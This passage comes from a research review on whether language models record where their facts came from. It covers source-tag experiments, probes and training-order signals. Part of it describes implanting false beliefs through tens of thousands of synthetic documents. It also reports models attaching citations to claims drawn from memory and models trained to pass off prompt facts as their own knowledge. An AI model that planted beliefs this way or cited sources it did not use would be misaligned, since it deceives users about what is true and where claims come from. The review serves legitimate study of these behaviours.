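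The model gave more of these answers when the definition had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the effect as small but significant, and it held over 20 repetitions with different random strings. They call it implicit meta-learning, because the model had learned how to learn without any algorithm designed for this. The training error was almost identical for the two tags, so the model had apparently memorised both sets of definitions about equally well, even though it used the reliable set more when answering questions.

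When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was wider than on the original questions. But the model did best on definitions with the third tag, which was new to it. The researchers don't know why. Perhaps an unfamiliar tag leads to larger errors and therefore larger updates, or perhaps the first stage of training reduced learning from the unreliable tag more than it increased learning from the reliable one. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

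The model relied on the tags more when they predicted accuracy better. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it and went by whether each definition agreed with the questions. At 95%, the tag mattered more than the agreement, and the model absorbed false definitions with the mostly reliable tag more than true definitions with the mostly unreliable one.

The effect became noticeable in Pythia models at about a billion parameters. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B, the larger GPT-Neo models and an image classifier, but results for T5, which has a different design, were much less clear. All these experiments used artificial data, and "reliable" meant only that a source agreed with other training text, so a group of websites that repeat the same conspiracy theory could look reliable.

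### Could the model still tell which tag it had seen?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether the model kept a record of the tag by training a linear probe on the first-stage model's activations during questions about aliases. The probe then had to predict which tag had appeared in the definitions of aliases it hadn't been trained on. Guessing would be right half the time. The questions didn't include the tag, so any trace of it had to come from the model's weights.

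The probe failed for the standard definitions, in which the tag came first. It succeeded for a model trained on definitions that put the alias first, then the tag, then the name. Yet with either word order, the model learned more from definitions with the reliable tag. A source can therefore influence learning even when a probe can't recover it afterwards.

Word order matters here for the same reason as in the toy memory. In "xyz qwerty Cleopatra", the model has to predict the tag from the alias, so a later question about xyz can make it recall the tag. It never has to do this in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where the tag comes first. Word order also affected learning. When the alias came after the name, the model performed very poorly and showed no preference for the reliable tag on direct questions about names, much as we would expect from the reversal curse.

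A web page usually shows its address or site name above the text. If developers leave that information in the training data, it comes before the facts, as the tag did in the definitions where the probe failed.

The failed probe is some evidence for the claim that models lose the source of a fact, because the training text contained the tag and the tag affected learning. But the same probe also failed to detect whether an alias had a definition at all, even though having one changed the model's accuracy. A nonlinear probe might do better, as might training the model further to output the tag.

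### How a tag could change learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two explanations, which could both be true. The first concerns gradients. For each text, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which determines how it changes the weights. If $g_d$ is the gradient for a definition, $g_q$ is the gradient for a related question and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small training step on the definition changes the error on the question by about

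$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta\, g_d \cdot g_q = -\eta\,\lVert g_d\rVert\,\lVert g_q\rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. The better aligned they are, the more the model improves on the question by learning the definition. If the other factors multiply to 0.1, for example, a cosine of 0.3 reduces the error by 0.03 and a cosine of 0.1 reduces it by only 0.01.

The researchers measured this alignment after the first stage, using definitions and questions from the second stage, which the model hadn't yet trained on. The gradients were better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag. They were also larger, which would strengthen the effect.

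The reason the first stage would produce this alignment is less clear. Training on small random batches is known to favour weights for which different examples have similar gradients, and this tendency weakens as batches get larger. The preference for the reliable tag also weakened with larger batches, and nearly disappeared when each step used almost the whole training set. However, the model's overall accuracy also fell, so the test isn't conclusive.

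The second explanation is selective retrieval, in which the model might store definitions with different tags in slightly different places and learn to retrieve only those stored with the reliable tag. New definitions would then go to the same places as old ones with the same tag. The failed probe makes it unlikely that the model works out an alias's tag before deciding whether to use its definition. Alternatively, the model might always look in the "reliable" place and get noise if nothing about the alias is there. The researchers find this plausible, but wonder why the probe couldn't detect the noise.

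The two explanations imply different things about whether the model retains sources. If gradient alignment fully explains the effect, the tag may no longer matter once the weights have changed. If selective retrieval is correct, the place where the model stores a definition is a rough record of its source, which would distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones but not one document from another.

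### Implanting a false fact with 40,000 documents

If models learn more from reliable sources, a false claim should be easier to implant when the training documents make it look credible. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this as part of a larger study of how firmly models believe false facts learned in further training. One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

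The researchers started with a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true. A language model used it to plan and write about 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, averaging about 500 tokens each. The researchers then trained a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They repeated this process for 24 false claims, from plausible news to obvious falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

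The model generally treated the claim as true unless it was among the most implausible. It used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and usually defended it against another model's arguments. AlphaEdit often changed one aspect of the claim without producing a coherent belief.

To test credibility, the researchers rewrote the finished documents in several ways. One version named only real, well-known people and institutions, another used fictional but believable ones, and a third had no names or affiliations. These changes made no difference to how strongly the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made many documents more generic, so credibility may not be the reason.

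The content of the documents mattered much more. Removing contradictions with the invented world from a set of poor documents, or stating the claim more directly, improved results substantially. Making the documents more realistic helped much less. Using more varied documents, with the total number fixed, had little effect on answers to direct questions but greatly improved the model's use of the claim in answering indirectly related ones.

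The training method also put a fixed marker, somewhat like a source tag, at the start of each synthetic document. The model did not have to predict this marker. Without it, the model tended to bring up the false fact in answers to unrelated questions. Adding the marker made the model mention the fact less often, but the model still believed it about as firmly. The marker therefore seems to have affected when the model used the information more than whether it accepted it.

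Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the model's activations distinguished implanted facts from real ones. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes to find the false ones. They included the true facts so that the probes couldn't succeed just by recognising synthetic documents. The probes still identified most of the false facts, but missed the most plausible ones. The researchers caution that even if probes can pick out a false fact, the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve it, since the probes might respond to quirks of the documents, such as frequent expressions of surprise.

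*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a blog post about smaller Llama models, describes a side effect of the same method. The author used a probe to score unrelated statements from 0 (false) to 1 (true). In the eight-billion-parameter model, the average gap between the scores of true and false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on false documents. This suggests that the model didn't simply set the false documents aside as a separate, unreliable source. But training on maths problems also reduced the gap, to 0.75, so the falsehoods may not be the cause.

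### Why the two results differ

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain why tags mattered in one and credible names didn't in the other:

| | Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Slocum and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign of reliability | A random tag in a fixed position | Names, affiliations and technical language |
| How the model could learn what it meant | Thousands of training questions that agreed or disagreed with the definitions | Associations from the model's original training |
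| Sources in one training run | Reliable and unreliable together | All of the same apparent credibility |
| Texts for each new claim | One definition, repeated ten times | 40,000 documents |
| What the model already knew | Nothing about the alias | Often the true fact that the claim contradicts |

The number of documents could easily hide a small effect of credibility. Suppose each credible document closes 0.1% of the remaining gap between the model's current belief and full belief, and each less credible document closes 0.08%. After 1,000 documents, the model would be 63% of the way to full belief with credible sources and 55% with the others. After 40,000, both would be practically 100%. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because everyday language weakened belief on some tests, which left room for a difference there.

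The sources' track record may matter more. The random tags perfectly predicted whether definitions agreed with the questions. A well-known name in a web document is a much weaker guide to reliability, since unreliable pages also mention famous scientists and universities. The model may therefore never have learned to rely on such names, even if it could have.

The results may also be compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a small effect by averaging over hundreds of aliases and 20 repetitions, while Slocum and colleagues report only that they found no strong effect. A better comparison would first give several invented newspapers different track records, then have each make a few new claims that the model has no other reason to believe or doubt.

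### Source tags in ordinary training

Both experiments fine-tuned models after their main training. Developers could also add source tags from the start of training. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments showed how much this might help when most of the training text is useless.

In one experiment, seven eighths of the training data consisted of biographies of 100 million invented people, so many that each person appeared less than once on average and the model could learn almost nothing about them. The remaining eighth contained the useful biographies, with each fact presented 100 times. The model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20 compared with training on useful biographies alone. When a special token preceded each useful biography, capacity fell by only a factor of two. With the token and 300 presentations of each useful fact, the model matched the capacity it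 reached after 100 presentations when trained on useful biographies alone.

Nobody told the model that the token marked useful text. "Useful" here meant that the facts appeared often enough to learn, not that they were true. When the junk repeated facts about only 1,000 people, it did no harm, even without a token. The size of the benefit probably also depends heavily on the mixture. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that how much a model learns from fact-rich text can change abruptly with that text's share of the training mixture or with the model's size.

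Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried something similar with real web pages. They put the website's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters scored an average of 56.7% on ten benchmarks after 160 billion tokens, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so adding the domains reduced the training data needed by a third.

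The benefit didn't depend on the model's existing associations with names like Wikipedia. When the researchers replaced each domain with a random string, the average score was still 56.7%. Short topic labels written by another model worked almost as well, at 56.6%. Labels seem to help by showing which documents belong together, by source or by topic. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise the more useful groups, as in the biography experiment, or may just better organise what it learns.

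These gains don't show that the model remembers where it learned anything. It might answer more questions correctly and still be unable to name any of its sources. The benchmarks test only whether the model's answers are correct, and it never had to predict the addresses during training. An address helped it predict the text that followed, as the tag did in the definitions where the probe failed.

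The model did learn what kinds of text to expect from different websites. On a set of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no web address in the prompt, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of a trivia site. These results show that the model links sources to types of content, but not that it links any particular fact to its source. Researchers could test for that by choosing facts that appeared on only one website and checking whether its address helped the model recall them more than the address of a similar site did.

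*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text have built-in expectations about the credibility of news outlets, and that these expectations correlate with a professional service's ratings. A model could have such expectations without remembering any article. Models also can't always act on a source's reputation. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), untrustworthy sources in the prompt influenced models' summaries even when the models were instructed to ignore them.

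### Which tags help, and when they hurt

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found an even larger benefit from full web addresses. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched ordinary training on 100 billion. Labels for a document's educational quality or its topic and format didn't help, and combining them with addresses removed the benefit. The researchers also tried Gao and colleagues' method but couldn't reproduce its gains, possibly because they used different data, models and evaluation software.

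A follow-up study, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, suggests that the quality and topic labels had been too coarse. The original quality scores had only three levels, and the topic and format labels had 576 combinations. The new study added two-digit quality scores and free-form topic descriptions. These are the average scores on nine benchmarks after 100 billion tokens:

| Text placed before each document | Average score |
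| --- | --- |
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Domain only | 47.2% |
| Rest of the address, after the domain | 46.9% |
| Quality score, coarse | 46.6% |
| Quality score, fine | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, coarse | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, fine | 47.3% |

The differences are small, but both kinds of detailed label did better than their coarse versions. A web address helps partly through its domain and partly through the rest, which often describes the page's topic. A detailed topic label helped about as much as the domain, even though it doesn't identify the source.

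The researchers also put labels after the documents and trained the model to predict them. This order could teach a model to name a source, and other researchers have used it with document identifiers for that purpose. It improved general performance less than putting labels first. Addresses at the end raised the average score only to 46.8%, while fine topic labels raised it to 47.3%. The model became very accurate at predicting fine quality scores, but judging a document that is in the prompt is much easier than recalling where a fact came from long after training.

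Tags can also do harm. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on strings of symbols from artificial grammars. Five choices between two sets of rules determined each grammar, which gave 32 possibilities. Half of the training strings began with labels for some or all of these choices, and the other half had no labels. The researchers then gave the models the beginning of a string, without labels, and measured how often they completed it grammatically:

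| Symbols in the prompt | No labels in training | Three of five labels | All five labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |

A model given the labels during training has less need to infer the grammar from the string. With only five symbols, probes could identify the grammar from the activations of the model trained without labels, but not from those of models trained with three or five labels. The difference had largely disappeared by 50 symbols. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi saw a similar but weaker effect with real text. Their web addresses raised the average score by about one percentage point when the prompt included five worked examples, but made almost no difference when it included none.

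In *Beyond URLs*, probes identified a document's author and quality more accurately in models trained with web addresses than in the ordinary model. The amount of text probably explains why the grammar results seem to contradict this finding. The probes used up to 100 tokens of each document, enough for a model to recognise a style, whereas the grammar models failed when they had only a few symbols. A question about a single fact is usually short and in the user's own words, so it gives the model few clues to the style of the document it learned the answer from.

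## Do a model's activations show where an answer came from?

A model's activations while it answers a question might contain some trace of where the answer came from, even if the question gives no clue. It should be easiest to detect whether the answer came from the prompt or the weights, since text in the prompt reaches the output at least partly by a different route from learned facts. It should be harder to tell whether the model learned a fact early or late in training, and hardest to tell which document it came from.

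### Prompt or weights

Many chat products search for relevant pages and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If a page states that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and the model answers "Paris", the answer could come from the page or from training. To tell which source a model uses, researchers write prompts that contradict what it learned. For example, they might state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital. An answer of "London" would come from the prompt and "Warsaw" from training.

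Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, tested whether the content of a passage really drives this choice. They took 113 questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could answer without help and added different passages to the prompt:

| Passage in the prompt | Answer the model gave without help | Contradicting answer | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supports the model's answer | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
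| Edited to contradict it | 31.0% | 63.7% | 5.3% |
| Edited, then paraphrased | 34.5% | 64.6% | 0.9% |
| Edited, with the words shuffled | 60.2% | 31.9% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated | 88.5% | 7.1% | 4.4% |

Paraphrasing the contradictory passage made little difference, but scrambling it halved its influence, so the model was responding to the passage's meaning and not just to the presence of extra text. However, this only shows what the model does when the passage and the weights disagree. In practice they usually agree, and then the original answer could have come from either.

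Whether a model answers from the prompt or from its weights can also depend on the question's wording and on unrelated text. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on contradictions like the one about Poland. In the most extreme case, rewording the question changed the share of memorised answers by 80 percentage points or more. Putting 128 tokens about plant biology between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B, but lowered it in several newer models.

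Irrelevant text can suppress recall even when it doesn't contradict the learned answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an earlier study in which six models disregarded learned answers in over 60% of cases once the prompt contained a passage, relevant or not. Unrelated passages had a much smaller effect in Yu and colleagues' experiment, so the size of the effect depends on the set-up. Still, if a memorised answer disappears when someone adds a passage, that isn't good evidence that the model used the passage.

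### A probe trained without contradictions

A probe trained on contradictions might learn to recognise how a model settles them instead of where an answer came from. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using prompts with only one available source. They chose a name from a Wikipedia passage and tested in three ways whether the model could supply it without the passage. If it could, they deleted every mention of the name, so a correct completion had to come from the weights. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the completion had to come from the prompt.

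The experiment used three models with seven or eight billion parameters and about 24,000 to 27,000 examples per model. A linear probe on a weighted mixture of layers scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the completion and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.5. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording carried some information about where the answer came from, but much less than the activations did.

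In these examples, three things always occur together: the answer comes from the prompt, the answer appears in the prompt, and the model failed to recall it beforehand. The probe could have learned to detect any of the three, so Brink and colleagues ran further tests to separate them.

When the prompt asked about a fact the model knew but included an unrelated passage, the probe attributed 92% of the answers to the weights, so it doesn't just detect whether the prompt contains a passage. When the passage answered a question the model could already answer by itself, the probe attributed 87% of the answers to the prompt, so it doesn't just detect whether the model knows the fact. Nobody knows the true source of the answers in the second test, though, so we can't tell how many of those attributions were right.

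The most demanding test used passages that contained the right answer in an unrelated context. The linear probe's score fell to 0.72, and a nonlinear probe's fell to 0.54, barely above chance. Both evidently relied to some extent on whether the answer appeared in the prompt, and the nonlinear probe did so almost entirely. Tests on contradictions can't rule out this reliance, because their prompts also contain only one of the two answers. The linear probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 on a set of contradictions it hadn't trained on, better than an earlier probe trained on contradictions.

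Even such an imperfect probe may be useful. When a question required memory and the passage was irrelevant, the error rate rose by up to about 70% if the probe judged that the model had relied on the passage. But the signal that best detects the source may not be the one that controls it. Yu and colleagues compared a model's activations on a contradicting passage and a supporting one. In Llama, the distance between the two sets predicted which source the model would follow, with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. The score was only 0.59 when they measured the change just along the direction in which such differences varied most.

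That direction was much better for changing the model's behaviour. In OLMo-2 7B, adding a vector along it switched 215 of 500 answers that had followed memory, while the model stayed right on 97% of prompts whose passage agreed with its memory. Changes of equal size in other directions were less selective. The activations were no better than the output as a predictor. In Llama, using the difference between the model's scores for the two answers as the predictor reached 0.99.

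### Memory heads and context heads

If some attention heads only supplied facts from the weights and others only copied from the prompt, their activity would show where an answer came from. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, proposed a division like this. They scored every head by how much it contributed to the memorised answer and to the answer in the prompt. They called the top 5% on the first score "memory heads" and the top 5% on the second "context heads". The two groups brought different information to the last token. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, also distinguished between heads that retrieve information from the prompt and heads that store facts about entities.

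Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that the same attention head can push a model away from or toward a false answer, depending on how the falsehood is presented. They gave Gemma 2B falsehoods about capital cities, either stated in a single sentence or supported by a coherent paragraph. Switching off one influential head raised the probability of the false answer by 13 percentage points with the single sentence, but lowered it by 17 points with the paragraph. Two of the four most influential heads showed this reversal.

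Interventions on several heads also interfered with each other. When a paragraph supported the falsehood, the memorised answer had a probability of 3%. Intervening on the three best heads raised this to 24%, but intervening on the ten best raised it only to 14%. Li and colleagues think this is because a head's behaviour depends on its input from earlier layers.

The two positions may be compatible. A head could mostly retrieve memorised facts in one kind of prompt and do something else in another, so Jin and colleagues' labels may be accurate for the prompts they used. But a fixed list of memory heads would then be an unreliable way to identify an answer's source. A probe doesn't need such a list, because it reads the residual stream, which contains the combined output of all the heads.

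### Citations attached to claims from memory

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests whether a model that cites pages in its prompt took its answer from them. The researchers found a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false value throughout the passages and their titles, then asked the question again. For example, if the passages say that a bridge opened in 1932, the researchers might change the date to 1955. If the model now answers "1955", it used the passages, and if it still answers "1932", it used its weights.

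Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory, with Llama-3.1-8B having the highest rate. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate generally rose with size, from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion.

In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, compared with 93% to 98% of the claims from the passages. The citations on claims from memory could not support them, because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage. If the passages had been left unedited, the same citations would have led to pages that agreed with the claims, and a reader would have had no reason to doubt the citations.

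The rates depend on how implausible the false value is. For the 14-billion-parameter model, moving a date by two to five years gave a rate of 8.5%, and moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 17.6%. The model probably relies more on its memory when a passage looks wrong. About a quarter of its answers included both the false value and the one it had learned, with an objection that the source seemed mistaken. The method also treats a claim as coming from memory if the model repeats it after the passage is edited, but the passage may still have contributed to the claim before the edit.

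Standard citation-checking software, which tests whether a passage supports a claim, did no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. The best method compared the probability of the disputed word with and without the passages, and scored 0.79 on average. Abbas and colleagues point out that even this method mainly measures what the model already knew, not what it used. Similarly, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that existing methods for tracing answers to parts of the prompt are near chance at separating the two sources when the prompt repeats what the model has learned.

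A model's stated source can also be wrong in the other direction. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained models to present facts from the prompt as their own knowledge.

### Earlier or later in training

For answers that come from the weights, the best evidence for any record of origin concerns when the model learned a fact. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, each renamed with a random alias. They divided the people into six groups and trained the model on one group after another, making five passes through each group's data. The groups were otherwise similar, so they differed mainly in when the model learned about them.

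Afterwards, the researchers asked a question that hadn't appeared in training, such as what an alias means, and recorded the activations before the model answered. They averaged these over each group:

$$c_s = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s} h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation vector for one alias and $n_s$ is the number of aliases in stage $s$. The six averages fell in the order of training along the direction $c_6 - c_1$, which points from the first stage to the last. The calculation forces the first and last averages apart, but it doesn't force the other four into order. The same direction also put the stages in order in training runs that the researchers hadn't used to compute it, with different aliases and differently worded questions. A direction computed from only the fifth and sixth stages also put the earlier stages in order.

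Averages can differ clearly even when individual cases overlap, so the researchers also trained linear probes to classify single aliases. They trained each probe on 80% of the aliases from two stages and tested it on the rest. Probes distinguished the first stage from the last with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart, especially early ones. When the aliases were more natural, such as "prickly cyan mouse", and the wording was more varied, accuracy for the first and last stages was about 80%.

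The result held in several Qwen2.5 models and in a larger Llama model trained with a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. It didn't depend on repetition, since one pass through five times as many different examples gave the same accuracy. The probes' accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers mixed all the groups from the start, shuffled the labels or used a model that hadn't trained on the aliases.

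In a separate experiment with only two stages, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model further to report which stage an alias came from. It was right for 79.8% of aliases that weren't part of this extra training, so the model itself can use the information, not just an outside classifier. But it needed extra training to report the stage, and there is no evidence that it uses the information when answering ordinary questions.

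### Recency, familiarity or confidence?

The probes might not be detecting time at all. Older facts have had longer to fade, so a probe could be measuring how well the model remembers an alias or how sure it is of its answer. The researchers tested several of these possibilities:

| What the signal might reflect | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the model first saw the group | Train on an early group again as a seventh stage | The group moved to the "most recent" end |
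| Only how recently it saw the group | Train for 30 more epochs on all groups mixed together | The order survived, but probe accuracy fell from over 90% to about 63% |
| Amount of training | Train one stage for 15 epochs instead of five | The group moved further towards the "most recent" end |
| Familiarity | Use the direction that separates aliases the model has seen from unseen ones | This direction also put the stages in order |
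| Confidence | Match the stages on seven statistics of the model's output | Accuracy barely changed at most token positions |

The first two tests show that neither the first exposure nor the latest one explains the signal by itself. After the mixed training, the model had seen every group equally recently, yet probes could still tell the first group from the last better than chance. An average over all exposures fits somewhat better, but the researchers doubt it explains everything, since accuracy stayed mostly flat after the first few mixed epochs. They suggest that training may not erase the distinction because it does no harm.

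Familiarity is the most serious alternative. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. By changing activations along these directions, they could make a model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about entities it didn't know when it would otherwise have refused.

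Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the difference in activations between seen and unseen aliases also puts the six training stages in order. They suggest that detectors of known entities may be picking up a richer record of time. It seems at least as plausible that the apparent record of time reflects familiarity, because an alias from the sixth stage, or one with three times as much training, should be more familiar than the others. A scale from unknown to very familiar would produce much of the same pattern even if the model didn't record when it saw each alias.

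The evidence against the confidence explanation is stronger. The researchers selected training examples for the probes so that the two stages matched on statistics such as the entropy of the output, which measures how spread out its probabilities are. If the probes had relied on those statistics, their accuracy should have fallen towards 50%. At eight of the last ten token positions, it fell no more than when the researchers removed the same number of examples at random. Matching the size and distribution of the activations gave a similar result. The researchers also sampled 20 continuations for each question to measure confidence over longer stretches of text, and controlling for this lowered accuracy by only a few points. These tests rule out the simplest versions of the confidence explanation, but a model could represent familiarity in ways that none of these statistics capture.

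The most informative result about sources comes from a smaller experiment in the same study. Every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. The model might learn someone's birth date in the first stage and their occupation in the second. Probes could identify a particular question's stage only about 60% of the time, and not at all after mixed training. The strong signal therefore belongs to the alias as a whole. A model might represent an entity as recently learned without recording when it learned each fact about that entity.

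Nobody seems to have tested whether this kind of record forms during a model's main training. The directions from separate runs were nearly parallel, which suggests that the model already had something like a recency direction before fine-tuning. Pretrained models do encode an approximate current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimated the "current year" of 13 models from the verb tenses they associate with different years, and the estimates were within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average. However, this gives one date for the whole model rather than a date for each fact. Developers also usually shuffle documents before training, so even a perfect record of training order would reveal little about who wrote each document.

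### Two competing answers are not two sources

When documents contradict each other, a model may learn both versions of a fact. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for where in the network these versions compete. They wrote biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half had two biographies that disagreed about one detail, either a university or an employer. They trained GPT-2 XL and three newer models on all the biographies, and trained a second copy of each model without the contradicting versions.

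They then gave each model a prompt such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of" and converted the residual stream at every layer into probabilities for the next word, a technique called the logit lens. The entropy of these probabilities measures the model's uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

It is zero if one word has all the probability and one bit if two words have half each.

In GPT-2 XL, which numbers its layers from 0 to 47, entropy fell at the same rate in both copies until layer 40. It then kept falling towards zero in the copy without contradictions but rose towards 1 in the other copy. The three newer models showed the same pattern in their own final layers. Both answers could be present much earlier, so this pattern doesn't show that the final layers store the competing facts. The logit lens detects information only once it takes a form that the output layer can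 turn into words, and Pham and colleagues note that it is less reliable in early layers.

The researchers also tried to switch a model from one answer to the other. For each fact, they picked the 30 attention heads that contributed most to each answer. Amplifying the heads for the alternative answer switched 84% to 99% of the models' answers about invented people, but only 48% to 78% of those about real people and events. After the researchers removed the heads that supported both answers, an average of 5 to 14 heads remained for each fact. Separate groups of heads may therefore carry the competing answers, at least in part.

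Pham and colleagues found little sign of a shared mechanism for resolving contradictions. They looked for attention heads that were among the top contributors in at least half of the contradictions, and found between 5 (in GPT-2 XL) and 27 (in Llama-3.2-1B). Copying in these heads' activations from the model without contradictions switched 5% to 52% of answers about invented people and 3% to 29% about real ones. The 52%, for Qwen3-4B, isn't negligible. The researchers regard the result as evidence against an easily found universal set of heads, but not as proof that none exists. They also left the MLP layers largely unexamined.

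None of this shows that the models keep two sources. Suppose one document says that Cavalli studied at Arden and another says Belmont. A model that gives each university a probability of 50% has learned both answers, but it would be in the same state if the documents had swapped claims. The toy memory of the disputed mountain behaves the same way without its tags. If both documents say Arden, there are two sources but only one answer, so we can't infer the number of sources from the number of competing answers.

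A model's uncertainty may not come from contradictory documents. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes a dataset of facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Augenstein's group measured conflict within a model's weights by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and calculating the entropy of the groups. But a model that learned nothing about Cavalli and guesses between two universities would score as high as one that learned both from conflicting biographies.

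The same project found that passages in the prompt changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that do. This is surprising because one might expect a model's answer to be harder to change when its training documents all agree. It suggests that the way a fact varied across those documents can affect how the model uses it later, even if the model can't identify any of them.

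### One document or another

A direct test of whether activations identify the source document would keep the fact the same and vary only the document. The 2024 experiment with random tags came close, but it used a fine-tuned model and only two tags. A search found no probe that identifies the training document behind an answer in an ordinary pretrained model. *LUMOS* (2026) used the most similar method. It traces knowledge from training data to a model's behaviour, but its linear probe predicts whether an answer is correct, not where it came from.

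Yu and colleagues tested the easier question of whether activations show that a passage in the prompt was also in the training data. In the May 2026 version of their paper, they compared each model's activations with and without the passage. They could separate passages that were supposedly in the training data from others with scores of 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. However, they labelled the passages by date, counting Wikipedia text from before March 2017 as training data and text from after February 2018 as outside it. A classifier might therefore do well by recognising differences between older and newer articles.

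The October version used exact labels. The order of Pythia's training data is public, so the researchers could compare passages a saved copy of the model had already trained on with passages from later in the same shuffled collection. The scores were between 0.505 and 0.510 for five Pythia models, no better than chance, and 0.508 for OLMo-2 7B. The change in labels is the most likely reason for the drop, but it may not account for all of it because the two versions tested different models.

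The OLMo test was too small to rule out a weak signal, since it had only an 80% chance of detecting a true score of 0.57. Other measurements of the activations might do better.

Identifying a document would take far more information than telling two training stages apart. If two stages are equally likely and a probe makes both kinds of error equally often, the information in its guess, for an accuracy of $a$, is

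$$1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits. This gives about 0.53 bits for the 90% accuracy on training stages and 0.05 bits for the 63% that remained after mixed training, against the 34 or so that a unique document identifier would take.

A more realistic first test would be to train a probe to identify which of two similar websites a fact came from. Researchers could search the public training data of Pythia or OLMo for facts that appear on only one of the sites. The probe would have to beat a classifier that sees only the question and answer.

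## Can a model name the document it learned a fact from?

A language model asked for a source might recall that a publication exists, give a correct reference for a claim, or name the document it learned the claim from. Only the last is provenance in the strict sense. Suppose a model cites Watson and Crick's 1953 paper for the claim that DNA is a double helix. The paper is real and supports the claim, but the model probably learned about the double helix from some of the many textbooks and web pages that describe it. It may even have picked up the reference from other papers' reference lists without training on the paper itself.

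### References without a search

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it without searching the web. The models had to give the title, authors, journal, year and an identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication). Repeated runs produced 24,518 responses, which the researchers put into four categories:

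| Category | Definition | Share of all responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifiable | The title matches a real paper and at least one identifier leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title matches a real paper, but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | The title matches no paper in four bibliographic databases | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refused to give a reference | 1.7% |

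A verifiable reference counted as correct in every field if its journal, year and listed authors also matched the paper's record. Across all models, 14.9% of responses met this standard. The five models released in 2026 did better, with 31.8% of responses correct in every field and 35.3% fabricated. The remaining third were refusals or references to real papers that got at least one field wrong.

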